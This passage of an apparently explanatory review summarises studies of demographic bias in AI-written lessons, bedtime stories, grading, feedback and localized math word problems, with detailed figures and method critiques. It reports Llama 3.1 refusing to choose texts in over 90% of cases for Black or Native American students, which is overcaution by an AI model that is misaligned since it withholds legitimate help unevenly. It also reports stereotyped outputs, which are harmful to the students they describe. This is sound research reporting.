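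| Student's identity | Choosing a text | Writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | GPT-4o chose simpler texts for female than for male students; reversed in Gemini and Llama | Reversed in Gemini and Llama, mixed in GPT-4o |
| Disability | Reversed in all three | Stereotyped in all three |
| Income | Mixed in GPT-4o, reversed in Gemini and Llama | Stereotyped in all three |
| National origin | Mixed in GPT-4o, reversed in Gemini and Llama | Stereotyped in all three |
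| Race or ethnicity | Mixed in GPT-4o, reversed in Gemini and Llama | Stereotyped in Gemini, mixed in GPT-4o and Llama |
| Religion | Mixed in GPT-4o, reversed in Gemini and Llama | Stereotyped in Llama, mixed in GPT-4o and Gemini |

The effect of mentioning a student's disability depended on the task. GPT-4o chose harder news items for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but it wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. A classroom tool that picks readings from a library could therefore err in the opposite direction from one that writes them, even if both use the same model.

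The reversals in the choosing task may come from confusion between two meanings of "high-level", advanced and broad overview, rather than bias. Many of the models also chose simpler texts than expected for "expert" and "high-income" students. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to justify this, its response was that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations.

In the writing task, reading levels for the reference labels rose in the expected order, from about grade 7 for a child to grade 13 for a college student and grade 20 for an expert, which makes the writing results easier to trust. But readability formulas can't distinguish a clear explanation from one that leaves out a step, so a lower grade level doesn't by itself mean a worse lesson.

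The largest difference in treatment is in refusals. In the choosing task, Llama 3.1 refused to pick any text in more than 90% of cases when the label was "black" or "native american", and in under 20% for every other label. A student who gets no explanation is worse off than one whose explanation is a grade too easy. The researchers removed the refusals before calculating the results, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

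Some of the written explanations contained stereotypes that no readability formula would detect. All the models often answered in Spanish when the student was Hispanic, even though the prompt was in English. GPT-4o suggested that a Hispanic student might have personal ties to the topic of border security, a suggestion it made for no other ethnic group. It also explained plumbing to a Christian student as a way of looking after what God has provided.

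### Income as a stand-in for ability

The models treated income much like ability, although nothing in the prompts linked a student's family income to what the student knew. Weissburg and colleagues note that in nearly all their experiments, the pattern for the income labels closely matched the one for "beginner", "average" and "expert". This match is stronger evidence that the models treated the two alike than income's high bias score is, because it reflects the pattern across labels rather than the size of the scores.

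In one pair of explanations, GPT-4o taught exchange rates to a low-income student through two friends who trade apples and oranges. For a high-income student, it assumed a background that might involve international business or investments. Trading fruit is a reasonable first example for any beginner, but income is a poor guide to whether a student is a beginner. A child whose parents send money to relatives abroad may know more about exchange rates than a wealthy classmate. The researchers selected this pair, so it doesn't show how often such contrasts occur.

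A more direct test would count markers of wealth, such as allowances, vacations and restaurant meals, in exercises that a model writes for students with different incomes. The closest counts in these studies come from children's stories. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, had models write stories for working-class and wealthy families. In the stories by Qwen-3-8B, a small Chinese model, the words that best distinguished the working-class set included "market" and "diligent", while those for the wealthy set included "creative" and "garden". These words don't show what share of the stories fit the pattern.

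*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether the family in each bedtime story seemed poor, middle-class or wealthy, but didn't vary class in the prompts. Neither study covers mathematics exercises.

Models may also be poor judges of this kind of bias. For StereoTales, their collection of stories by 23 models, Le Jeune and colleagues asked people and the models to rate how harmful associations were. Profession, education, employment and income accounted for most of the harmful associations in the stories. The models rated associations involving education, employment and income as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful. A teacher who asks a chatbot to check a worksheet it wrote may therefore get a better check for gender stereotypes than for class stereotypes.

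### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Bedtime stories also allow a closely matched test of gender. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared stories for daughters and sons written by 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. The prompt specified the storyteller, the child's gender, the family's country of origin and a length of 100 to 200 words, but not the child's interests.

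The plan called for 67,200 stories, with 12 storytellers (from mother to family doctor), 35 countries and five stories for each combination. After removing refusals and failed outputs, the researchers had 62,873. They used published dictionaries to count several kinds of words, including agency words, which concern acting and achieving, and communion words, which concern care and connection.

Agency words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and communion words were 6.7% less frequent. The average story had about 186 words, which makes it possible to convert the study's rates into words per story:

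| Type of word | Per story for a daughter | Per story for a son | Change in the word rate for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 6.0 | 6.5 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 9.2 | 8.6 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 7.0 | 6.0 | −14.4% |
| Assertiveness | 3.1 | 3.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 3.9 | 4.4 | +13.0% |
| Family | 0.93 | 0.89 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.003 | 0.007 | +112.4% |

Two stories for a son thus contain, on average, one more agency word than two stories for a daughter. Nobody would notice this in a single story, but over a year of nightly stories, a son would hear about 185 more agency words than a daughter, out of roughly 2,400, and about 225 fewer communion words. Career words more than doubled for sons, but even sons would hear only one in about 145 stories, so the percentages need the counts beside them.

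Communion words were rarer and agency words more common for sons than for daughters in the combined results for each of the 35 countries and each of the 12 storytellers. The differences varied in size. For families from the Philippines, agency words were only 0.4% more frequent for sons, compared with about 16% for families from Iran.

Newer models were not reliably better. The researchers divided agency words by communion words. This ratio was 16% higher for sons overall and about 49% higher in the stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models they tested. Mistral 7B, an older and much smaller model, showed almost no difference.

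The study's human ratings help in interpreting the counts. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each pair matched by model, storyteller and country, and judged which story showed more of each of five qualities, including assertiveness and warmth. They largely agreed, with agreement scores between 0.76 and 0.80 for four of the qualities, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

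Their judgments correlated fairly well with the counts of communion words (0.67), but the correlation for agency words (0.25) was weak enough that it could be due to chance. So the drop in communion words probably reflects a difference in warmth that readers can perceive. The rise in agency words is much weaker evidence that sons hear about more assertive heroes. A story can call its hero brave and strong while someone else solves the problem, and the dictionaries count words about every character.

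The researchers report how closely the ratings agreed, but not how often the raters found the son's story more assertive or by how much. The raters were young adults with engineering backgrounds, not children. Ratings from another model wouldn't make up for these limitations, since a recent GPT model that rated the same pairs agreed only weakly with the people. An experiment on one small model's internal workings did not find a cause for the difference.

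### Deserts, dragons and a girl called Luna

A family's ethnicity changes a bedtime story far more visibly than the child's gender does. Rooein and colleagues collected 5,531 stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, using prompts in which a parent gave a nationality, an ethnicity, a religion or none of these. They then trained a program to guess details such as the family's ethnicity and the child's gender from the story alone. It identified the ethnicity 85% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have been right 17% of the time. For gender, the corresponding figures were 58% and 33%.

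Individual words show how it could do so well. The word "desert" had a correlation of 0.87 with stories for Middle Eastern parents, where 1 would mean it appeared in all of their stories and no others. "Dragon" and the names Ling and Mei were typical of stories for Asian parents. Stories for African American parents often had a hero called Kofi, a Ghanaian name. Those for White parents had forests and characters called Lily or Luna.

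Stories for children from outside the West gave more space to heritage, tradition and family. A culturally responsive teacher might want something similar, and a child may enjoy a single story about a wise ancestor, but repeating these themes is a problem. The stories for Italian parents varied the most and those for Sri Lankan parents the least, so a Sri Lankan family would hear stories that were more alike. Descriptions of girls were also narrower, with 55% more details about appearance than descriptions of boys.

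Ouyang and colleagues extended this design to eight languages. They combined 27 nationalities with religion, class, the parent's role and the child's gender, and generated 349,920 stories with three small open models. The two larger models used words about caring for others more often for girls in every language tested. Other differences depended on the language. Qwen-3-8B linked boys with intellect most strongly in Arabic and Russian, while Llama-3.1-8B linked them with agency most strongly in Japanese and Spanish.

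The smallest model, which has one billion parameters, showed almost no gender difference. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than to fairness. A publisher who chose a model by its bias score alone might therefore choose the one that produces the worst writing.

StereoTales covers larger and more recent models. Le Jeune and colleagues fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. They then checked which other traits the model added, using a measure called lift:

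> lift = P(added trait | fixed trait) ÷ P(added trait)

If 10% of all characters are poor but 30% of disabled characters are, the association between disability and poverty has a lift of 3. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. They found 1,580 of these and had 247 people in the United Kingdom rate how harmful they were. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and more capable models did no better.

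About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. English stories often described Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages the researchers connect with developing countries. Other associations, such as the one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

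The share of associations that depend on language is probably somewhat too high, because each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language. An association could pass the statistical test in Dutch and narrowly miss it in French. But the French, Italian and Dutch results remained similar when the researchers resampled the data, which suggests that at least part of the regional pattern is real. British raters may also have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognize as harmful.

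### Correct answers, grades and feedback

Identity can also affect how a model judges a student's work. In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) showed five models a problem with one correct and one incorrect answer and asked whether a White, Black or Asian student had written each. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo attributed 82% of the correct answers to the White student. Overall, the models attributed correct answers in mathematics and coding least often to the Black student.

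No teacher would ask this question, and the options didn't include "impossible to tell". The result shows which association a model uses when it has to guess. GPT-4o declined to answer 14% of the mathematics questions when the options were racial labels, but no model declined when the options were names typical of each group.

In a more realistic test, Zhou and Di Eugenio had four of the models grade the same solution under different student identities. GPT-4o changed its grade for 17% of the mathematics problems when the student's race changed, while Claude 3 Sonnet never did. But GPT-4o also changed 9% of its grades when only a meaningless placeholder for the name changed, so about half of its inconsistency may have nothing to do with race. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed more of its essay grades with placeholders (13.3%) than with race (10%), which contradicts the researchers' claim that identity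 consistently mattered more than the placeholders.

The direction of the grading differences doesn't match the guesses about authorship. The largest racial gap in GPT-4o's mathematics grades favored Black students over White students, though it could have been chance. The clearest gaps were in essays, where three of the four models graded Hispanic students above Asian students for identical work. GPT-4o did this on 13.3% of the essays. All the essay figures are multiples of about 3.3%, which suggests a sample of 30, so 13.3% would be only four essays.

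Written feedback can show bias in more ways than a grade can. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports a study in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen of Stanford University had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models comment on 600 persuasive essays by 8th graders. They first gave the models no information about the writers, then added randomly assigned descriptions, and finally replaced the descriptions with names typical of a race or gender.

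In the examples, a White student got advice to give more specific evidence from the article, while a Latino student got reminders about capital letters and standard English, and a suggestion to mention family responsibilities. Boys got direct criticism, while girls got phrases like "I love your confidence". One comment to a girl suggested explaining how community service helps "girls like us". The models gave more praise to students described as unmotivated but concentrated on their spelling and grammar, whereas students described as motivated got more advice on argument and structure.

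These comments suggest that a student could hear only about capital letters and not learn that the argument needs evidence, even if every correction is right. Sparks gives examples rather than rates, so we can't tell from them how often a student would miss useful advice. The study also left out the newest models of 2026.

### Why a short bias test is not enough

Companies often test models for bias with short, standardized questions. One well-known set, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, according to Le Jeune and colleagues, yet no model tested in StereoTales was free of harmful associations.

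*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether short tests can predict bias in longer texts, looking only at gender and occupation. The short tests required the model to identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about, for example, a physician and a secretary, or measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". The longer texts were bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and short paragraphs for people learning English.

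The researchers used three measures. Skew is the average preference for men over women across 40 occupations. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split, in either direction. Stereotype is the average preference for the gender that dominates the occupation in reality. A model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could have a skew of zero because the two errors cancel, but its neutrality and stereotype scores would be as bad as possible.

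They applied these measures to seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. In the short tests, the middle-sized of the three Llama models looked least biased on all three measures. In the long tasks, it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine on average.

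A good score on a short test is weak evidence about bias in a worksheet, although this finding comes from only seven old models in two families and doesn't rule out a useful short test. Results also varied between the long tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories could do badly on language exercises. The bedtime studies show that a child's gender or ethnicity can change what a model writes, but the size of the effect in a story is therefore a poor guide to its size in a set of word problems.

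### Adapting to a learner or to a stereotype

Some of the differences found in these audits could help a student. A beginner in English may need shorter sentences, and a reply in Spanish is useful to someone who reads Spanish better. Weissburg and colleagues cite research in which students, especially those from marginalized groups, do better with a teacher they can relate to. They don't settle when accommodation becomes stereotyping.

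Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when nobody has stated the child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. This rule allows a story about dragons for a girl who likes them, but not a pattern of giving daughters stories about flowers by default across thousands of families. The rule works less well for culture, because a family that mentions its Iranian background probably does want the story to reflect it. In that case, it is better to check whether the model's stories show more than one kind of Iranian childhood.

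To set the difficulty, a teacher can often replace the student's identity with the learning need it stands for. In a lesson on exchange rates, the model can work out what to explain if the prompt says that the student "has not yet learned to multiply decimals," but "low-income" doesn't indicate what the student knows. Katrina Sacurom, a 5th grade teacher in Texas whom Sparks interviewed, does this with a writing coach she built. She leaves out personal context and gives the model her grading criteria and a goal, such as helping a student who usually writes one to three sentences write four or five.

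A model can make a lesson worse by leaving something out to meet a learner's real need. A student learning English may benefit from a note about capital letters, but should still hear that the argument needs evidence. A teacher can check for this by requesting the same feedback without the description of the student and seeing what advice the adapted version lacks.

Leaving out identity also causes a problem, because the model then returns to its defaults, such as a star student called Sarah. The teacher can avoid both problems in the setting of an exercise by specifying the details, such as a girl called Amina who buys bus tickets in Nairobi, with the current fare in shillings. That takes more work than writing "for a Kenyan student", and the teacher has to know the fare.

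## Word problems adapted for other countries and languages

A teacher who doesn't know local details, such as the bus fare in Nairobi, can ask a language model to adapt an existing word problem for another country. In mid-2025, Suchdev and Lovato tested how models do this by having Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt 60 problems from GSM8K into seven languages: Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi for pupils in India, Urdu and Sindhi for Pakistan, and Italian and Sicilian for Italy.

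The prompt told the model to act as an elementary school math teacher in the country, translate one problem, and adapt it "so that it fits the cultural context of students" there. It did not specify which details to change. Each model adapted each problem once per language, for a total of 60 × 3 × 7 = 1,260 translations. The English problems contain 309 marked details, so the researchers had 309 × 21 = 6,489 results to code, including details that a model left unchanged.

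### Five labels for what happened to a detail

For each translation, GPT-4.1 proposed the phrase that matched each English detail, and a person checked the match. Google Translate then turned the phrase back into English (back-translation), and a coder gave the detail one of five labels. Three of the examples below come from Claude's Sicilian version of the tooth fairy problem, and the other two are constructed.

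| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Same item as in English | The tooth fairy becomes "Fatina di li denti", also a tooth fairy |
| Localized | A local item of the same type | Sharon becomes Carmela, and dollars become euros |
| Generalized | A vaguer item of the same type | The tooth fairy becomes "a fairy" (constructed) |
| Type changed | An item of a different type | The sign "$" becomes the word "euro" |
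| Missing | Nothing in the translation corresponds to it | Carmela finds the money, and nobody leaves it (constructed) |

These labels don't show whether a change was right. "Localized" would apply both to a typical Sicilian name and to one that no Sicilian child has. A "preserved" detail isn't necessarily a failure either, since many Italian children also hear about a tooth fairy.

The study has no label for amounts of money, so it doesn't record whether a tooth worth five dollars became a tooth worth five Pakistani rupees (about two US cents) or whether the model raised the number.

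The models were very consistent about some kinds of details and divided on others:

| Kind of detail | Results coded | Preserved | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 1,176 | 4% | 96% |
| Names of currencies | 105 | 0% | 94% |
| Food items | 126 | 8% | 87% |
| Units of measurement | 336 | 45% | 38% |
| Occupations | 210 | 52% | 30% |
| Mythical characters | 42 | 14% | 14% |
| Life events, such as a wedding | 105 | 93% | 4% |
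| Roles, such as "student" | 105 | 99% | 1% |

The models thus localized surface culture most consistently. Preserving a role such as "student" seems harmless, since every country in the study has students. In most cases, the models made mythical characters vaguer, replaced them with something of another type or dropped them, so the Sicilian fairy appears to have been an exception.

The coding depended heavily on back-translation. Neither coder knows Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, and the main coder, a native speaker of Urdu and Sindhi, speaks Hindi and Punjabi but reads them only in Latin letters. The second coder, a native Hindi speaker, labeled a sample of 966 results and agreed with the main coder on 91% of them.

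Agreement between the two coders, corrected for chance, was highest for Bengali, at 0.91 out of 1. Neither coder knew Bengali, but they could agree this closely because both read the same English back-translations. Their agreement shows that the labels are clear enough to apply consistently, but it doesn't show that the back-translations were accurate. The researchers asked lab members who knew the languages about ambiguous cases, but an error that looked unambiguous in English would not have been referred to them.

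### How often the models agreed

All three models got the same label for a detail in 62.5% of cases, and they agreed on both the label and the substitute in 33.5%. When they made the same type of choice, they arrived at the same result 53.7% of the time. For example, all three might replace the name Sarah for Italian pupils, but one might choose Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara.

The 53.7% figure overstates how often the models chose the same replacement, because it includes details that all three preserved, which match by definition. But some of the disagreements would make no difference to a pupil. Dollar signs account for a tenth of all the coded details. If one model writes "€5" and another writes "5 euro", the study counts a disagreement even though the amount is the same, because the first model localized the sign and the second changed its type.

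Claude and GPT-4.1 were the most alike, with the same label in 77.0% of cases and the same label and substitute in 49.7%. Gemini and GPT-4.1 were the least alike, at 71.5% and 43.4%. Claude localized the most, GPT-4.1 preserved the most and Gemini changed the type most often. This pattern recurred across the seven languages.

Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision, because it determines which names, foods and places pupils read about. Their design can't fully support this, because each model adapted each problem only once per language, at a temperature of 0.7, which adds random variation. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between models is due to chance. The differences in how readily each model localizes are better evidence, since chance would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in seven languages.

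Disagreement between models is a fault only for details with one correct answer, such as a country's currency. If two models give different currencies for Italy, they can't both be right. But a pupil loses nothing if one worksheet is about Giulia and the next is about Chiara, and a school whose teachers use several models may get a wider range of names than a school that uses one.

The researchers accept that many substitutes can be equally good, and Suchdev and Lovato note in slides about the study that the models aren't designed to give the same results. They worry that the models' substitutes differ while each model draws on a narrow set. That concern depends on how narrow each set is.

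### Measuring variety in bits

Like Nguyen and colleagues, the researchers measured variety using entropy, which depends on how many different items a set contains and how evenly they occur:

> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is item i's share of the set, and the sum covers all the different items. If a set of problems uses eight names equally often, each name has a share of 1/8. Since log₂(1/8) is −3, the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. If the set uses only two names equally often, the entropy is 1 bit. Each bit lost halves the number of equally common names.

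Uneven use of names also lowers entropy. If Ali appears in four of eight problems, Fatima in two, and Bilal and Sana in one each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Four equally common names would give 2 bits.

Suchdev and Lovato sorted the details into 26 categories, calculated the entropy of each category in the English problems and in the back-translations, and averaged the differences. The average change was a decrease for all 21 pairs of language and model. The smallest loss was 0.06 bits, in Gemini's Sicilian versions, and the largest 0.30 bits, in Gemini's Hindi versions. The mean loss was 0.21 bits, or 0.25 with a correction for small samples. The 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero for 19 of the 21 pairs.

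A loss in all 21 pairs is less striking than it sounds. When every English item in a category is different, the category already has the maximum entropy for its size, so translation can only preserve or reduce it. Small categories are especially likely to start at or near this maximum.

Many of the 26 categories had losses near zero, but the researchers rightly warn that a zero in a small category is weak evidence that the models kept its variety. Of the comparisons that involved five items or fewer, 82% showed no difference at all, against 6% of those with more than 20.

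### Fewer names

The entropy of personal names fell much more, by 2.64 bits on average, which is like going from 50 equally common names to eight. If the overall average weights all 26 categories equally, names account for about half of the loss.

Back-translation could create an apparent loss of variety by merging different words. A Hindi translation may use "shaadi" for both "wedding" and "marriage", and Google Translate may then return "marriage" both times. The entropy of life events fell by 0.59 bits, the second-largest loss of any category, even though the coders labeled 93% of them as preserved. Preserved details can't reduce variety, so most of that loss probably comes from wording.

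The money category has a similar problem. Its entropy fell by 0.87 to 0.94 bits in Urdu and Sindhi with all three models. The English problems contain both "$" and "dollars", which count as two values. A translation that uses "rupees" for both is therefore less varied by this measure, even though it is what the teacher asked for.

Merging is a less plausible explanation for names. Google Translate mostly spells them out in Latin letters, and inconsistent spellings, such as Ayesha and Aisha, would make the names look more varied than they are. Google Translate would have to merge about six different names into each remaining one to produce a loss of 2.64 bits. Counting the names in their original scripts would settle the question, and the researchers plan to release the data needed to do this.

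The models therefore probably reused a small set of names. This may be partly because each prompt contained only one problem, so a model had no record of the names it had already used. Asking for ten adapted problems in one request might give a different result, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't include a human comparison, and teachers who adapted the same 60 problems might also have returned to a few popular names.

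Entropy measures how varied the names are but not which communities they come from. In India, a name often suggests a person's religion and sometimes caste. Eight equally common names would have the same entropy whether they came from one community or several, so a full audit would also have to check whether any communities are left out.

### Egg hunts at Eid

One of the 60 problems involves an Easter egg hunt. In Urdu and Sindhi, models turned it into an "egg search competition on Eid", although egg hunts aren't part of the Muslim festival. Suchdev and Lovato take this as evidence that models sometimes apply a rule, such as replacing a Western holiday with a regional one, without changing the customs to match.

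Coding each detail separately can't detect this kind of error, because replacing Easter with Eid counts as localization and keeping the eggs counts as preservation. The arithmetic still works, and only someone who reads the whole problem and knows the festival will notice that the eggs don't belong. A teacher in Karachi would probably see it. A teacher in London who wanted to include her Pakistani pupils might not, and the problem would then give the rest of the class a false idea of Eid.

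The researchers also found that the models kept American grade terms like "third-graders" everywhere, although a child of that age is in "terza elementare" in Italy, "Class 3" in Pakistan and "Standard 3" in India. The evidence is better for Urdu and Sindhi than for Italian, because the main coder reads those two languages and could see which term the translation used. If a model had written "terza elementare" in Italian, the back-translation would naturally have been "third grade", which looks like the American original. Suchdev and Lovato treat grade names as a deeper feature than food or money because they reflect how a country organizes its schools. But a grade name is also a visible label, and a model could replace it as easily as it replaces a currency.

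### Taka in India

Bengali is spoken in both Bangladesh and eastern India. Although the prompt specified pupils in India, the study's coders recorded the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 Bengali cases (76.2%). The Hindi versions always used Indian rupees. Suchdev and Lovato call the Bengali error regional misattribution, meaning that a model associates a language with the wrong country.

However, much of this figure may be a coding mistake, because "taka" is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee. Islam writes in *Taka*, an entry in the encyclopedia Banglapedia, that people in Bengal have always called the rupee by this name. It is the rupee's official Bengali name in the Indian state of West Bengal and appears in the Bengali text on Indian banknotes. A model that wrote "5 taka" for a child in Kolkata would have used the word the child uses in shops. Google Translate would probably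 return "taka", which looks like foreign money to a reader who doesn't know Bengali.

Some of the 77 cases may still be real errors, for example if a translation explicitly mentioned Bangladesh. The taka sign (৳) would be weaker evidence, because Bengali texts in India sometimes use it for rupees. A Bengali speaker from India would have to read all 77 cases before anyone could use the 76.2% figure as an error rate.

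The study's other example is a Bengali version that replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. This is a more convincing sign of the wrong country, but still not a clear one, because Rabindranath Tagore, who was from Kolkata, wrote the song decades before Bangladesh existed, and many Bengalis in India know it.

A cleaner test would be to request each problem in Bengali twice, once for India and once for Bangladesh. If the two versions had the same cities, songs and school exams, the country in the prompt would not be affecting those details. The same comparison would work for Punjabi, which people speak in both India and Pakistan.

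The models did change different kinds of details for different broad regions. The researchers compared how the five labels were distributed in each pair of languages, on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones. Urdu and Sindhi were 0.18 apart, and the three Indian languages, including Bengali, were 0.23 to 0.25 apart. The South Asian languages were 0.30 to 0.39 away from Italian and Sicilian. These distances don't measure whether the models chose the right substitutes.

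Researchers can also lump different countries together. In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) adapted GSM8K for several parts of the world to test whether models solve the original US versions more accurately. They made separate versions for India, China, Japan and Korea but put Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria into a single "pan-African" category, although each of these countries has its own currency.

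### Replacing names from a list

One way to avoid a model's habits is to have people choose the substitutes. In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) describe a localization pipeline in which a model finds the details to replace and people supply the replacements. It covers 18 languages used in Africa, including Swahili, Amharic and French. Most are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists in them. They built the pipeline to create material for testing and training AI models, but a publisher could use the same steps to make worksheets for pupils.

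Their example is a problem in which Mandy owes Benedict $100 at a monthly interest of 2% and repays him after three months.

1. The pipeline starts with the English problem and an ordinary Swahili translation, which still contains Mandy, Benedict and the dollar sign.
2. A language model lists the personal names, organizations and currencies in the English text.
3. A program looks up a replacement for each in a database that volunteers compiled. Mandy becomes Camari, Benedict becomes Julani and the dollar becomes the shilling. The volunteers chose names that suit both men and women, so that the pronouns remain correct.
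4. The program inserts the replacements into the English text, which now begins "Camari owes Julani shilingi 100".
5. The model receives the original English problem and its Swahili translation as an example, and translates the altered English in the same way.
6. The program checks that the old names are gone, that the new ones are present and that the result closely resembles the ordinary translation in length and wording. If a check fails, the pipeline returns the ordinary translation.

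The researchers checked every test problem by hand, and a sample of the training problems. About 86% of the test problems contained at least one name, organization or currency to replace.

To test whether the extra steps helped, Azime and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro directly to localize problems. Three people judged each result valid or invalid, and the pipeline produced more valid localizations. Direct prompting worked well when a name had an obvious equivalent in the other language, but it often left the English names in the translation. Some of the pipeline's failures involved names and organizations that the model didn't recognize in step 2.

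This seems to conflict with Suchdev and Lovato's audit, in which models localized 96% of personal names when asked directly. The two studies used different models, languages and prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro is older than any of the three models in the audit, and most of the African languages have much less digital text than Hindi or Italian. A teacher with a newer model may therefore not need a pipeline to replace names like Mandy and Benedict. A pipeline would still give the teacher control over the replacements, and a longer list of names can provide more variety than the ones a model uses most often.

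The list has to be good, though. Standard Swahili spelling uses the letter c only in "ch", so Camari is an odd choice for the showcase example. The volunteers also compiled the database by language rather than by country. That suits Amharic, whose speakers live mainly in Ethiopia, but French is an official language in many African countries with different currencies and different common names. A separate list for each country would prevent the regional errors that a single French list would build into every problem that used it.

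The pipeline keeps the original numbers and allows only one currency per problem, to avoid conversions. This protects the mathematics but can make the story implausible. Mandy's $100 becomes 100 shillings, which in Kenya is less than one US dollar, an unlikely sum to lend for three months at interest. Multiplying the amount by 100 would make the loan more realistic, but for young children the larger numbers could change the problem's difficulty more than the unfamiliar setting did.

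Azime and colleagues also leave foods and animals unchanged, because replacing them tended to produce sentences that made no sense in context. Their method would therefore keep the Easter egg hunt in a problem about one. A Pakistani pupil would get an unfamiliar custom instead of a false version of a familiar one, which is arguably the better mistake, since a teacher can explain Easter. But the method can't produce a problem about something children in the region actually do. The researchers call for more problems based on a community's everyday activities, and they recommend human localization wherever there is money for it.

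### What teachers make of adapted problems

Neither study had teachers in the target countries rate the adapted problems. The three people who judged the pipeline's output assessed whether each localization was valid, but a valid localization can still be unsuitable for a class. Suchdev and Lovato plan to survey native speakers of all seven languages about the quality of the language, the cultural fit and whether the problem's reasoning is preserved. Such a survey could also resolve the question of the taka.

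In *Mathfish* (2024), a study of whether models can write problems that meet US curriculum standards, US teachers reviewed model-generated problems. Some found the attempts at culturally responsive problems superficial, with activities about "celebrating diversity". One teacher objected that a request for culturally responsive material had led to a story about an African village, which wasn't relevant to most students in the US.

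The researchers suggest that such prompts may have contained too little information about the class. The words "culturally responsive" don't indicate whether the pupils live in rural Texas or the Bronx. The prompts in Suchdev and Lovato's audit did name a country and a language, but a country describes a class only very roughly, since an Indian pupil who speaks Punjabi may live in a village or in Delhi.

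Teachers also know about limits unrelated to a story's authenticity. One reviewer, a teacher, pointed out that public schools in their state could not legally teach a problem mentioning same-sex marriage and nonbinary people. A native speaker who doesn't teach there might well have approved it.

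## Whether worked solutions get less accurate when the setting or language changes

A pupil may ask a chatbot to solve a problem with prices in Haitian gourdes, or ask for help in Tamil. The pupil gets worse help if the model makes more mistakes with gourdes than with dollars, or skips a step in Tamil that it explains in English. These mistakes are easier to count than stereotypes because most school problems have one right answer. Researchers test the effect of the setting by changing the names, foods and money in an English problem, and the effect of language by translating the problem.

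### American problems set in other countries

In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,198 GSM8K problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Somalia, Suriname and the Solomon Islands. They compiled lists of local names, foods and places by hand, then used a script to insert them without changing the numbers. Fourteen models from 2024 and early 2025 attempted every problem three times. A problem counted as solved only if all three answers were correct.

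All 14 models scored lower on all six adapted sets than on the originals. The average drop ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia. Phi-3 Medium, a fairly small Microsoft model, had the largest single drop, 6.3 points on the Solomon Islands set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the problems a model solved in one version but not the other. If the setting made no difference, these should split about evenly. Llama 3.1 70B solved 75 problems only in the original and 30 only in the Moldovan version, which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20 only in the original and 17 only in the Haitian version, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Of the 84 comparisons, 51 had a p-value below 0.05, but none of these involved Claude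 3.5 Sonnet or Mistral Saba, a model trained on Middle Eastern and South Asian text. But the abstract describes the whole range of drops, including Claude's 0.3 points, as statistically significant.

In one problem, John fills a pool of 120 cubic feet at "$.1 per cubic foot", which costs $12. In the Haitian version, Barbarah pays "HTG .1", but GPT-4o used a price of 1 gourde and answered 120 gourdes. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model ignored the decimal point because gourde prices rarely have decimals.

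Formatting errors may also have lowered accuracy. The adapted problems contain stray spaces, probably because the script split each text into pieces and rejoined them. In a problem for Suriname, ".75 gift bags" became ". 75 gift bags". Some pronouns also no longer match the names. In one problem, a Moldovan called Aleksandr mows the lawn and it "took her 4 hours". The researchers could have measured the effect of these faults by running the same script with a new set of American names.

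Such a control would also help account for memorization. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen it in training. A model may do better on the original wording than on any rewritten version, whether set in Haiti or Ohio.

*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* has the same weakness. It tests six open models on five adapted versions (India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa) of 1,319 problems each, using five wordings of the request. The largest average drop was 13 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on the African version. But most of that drop comes from one of the five wordings, where accuracy fell from 77% to 33%. Without that wording, the average drop is about 5 points.

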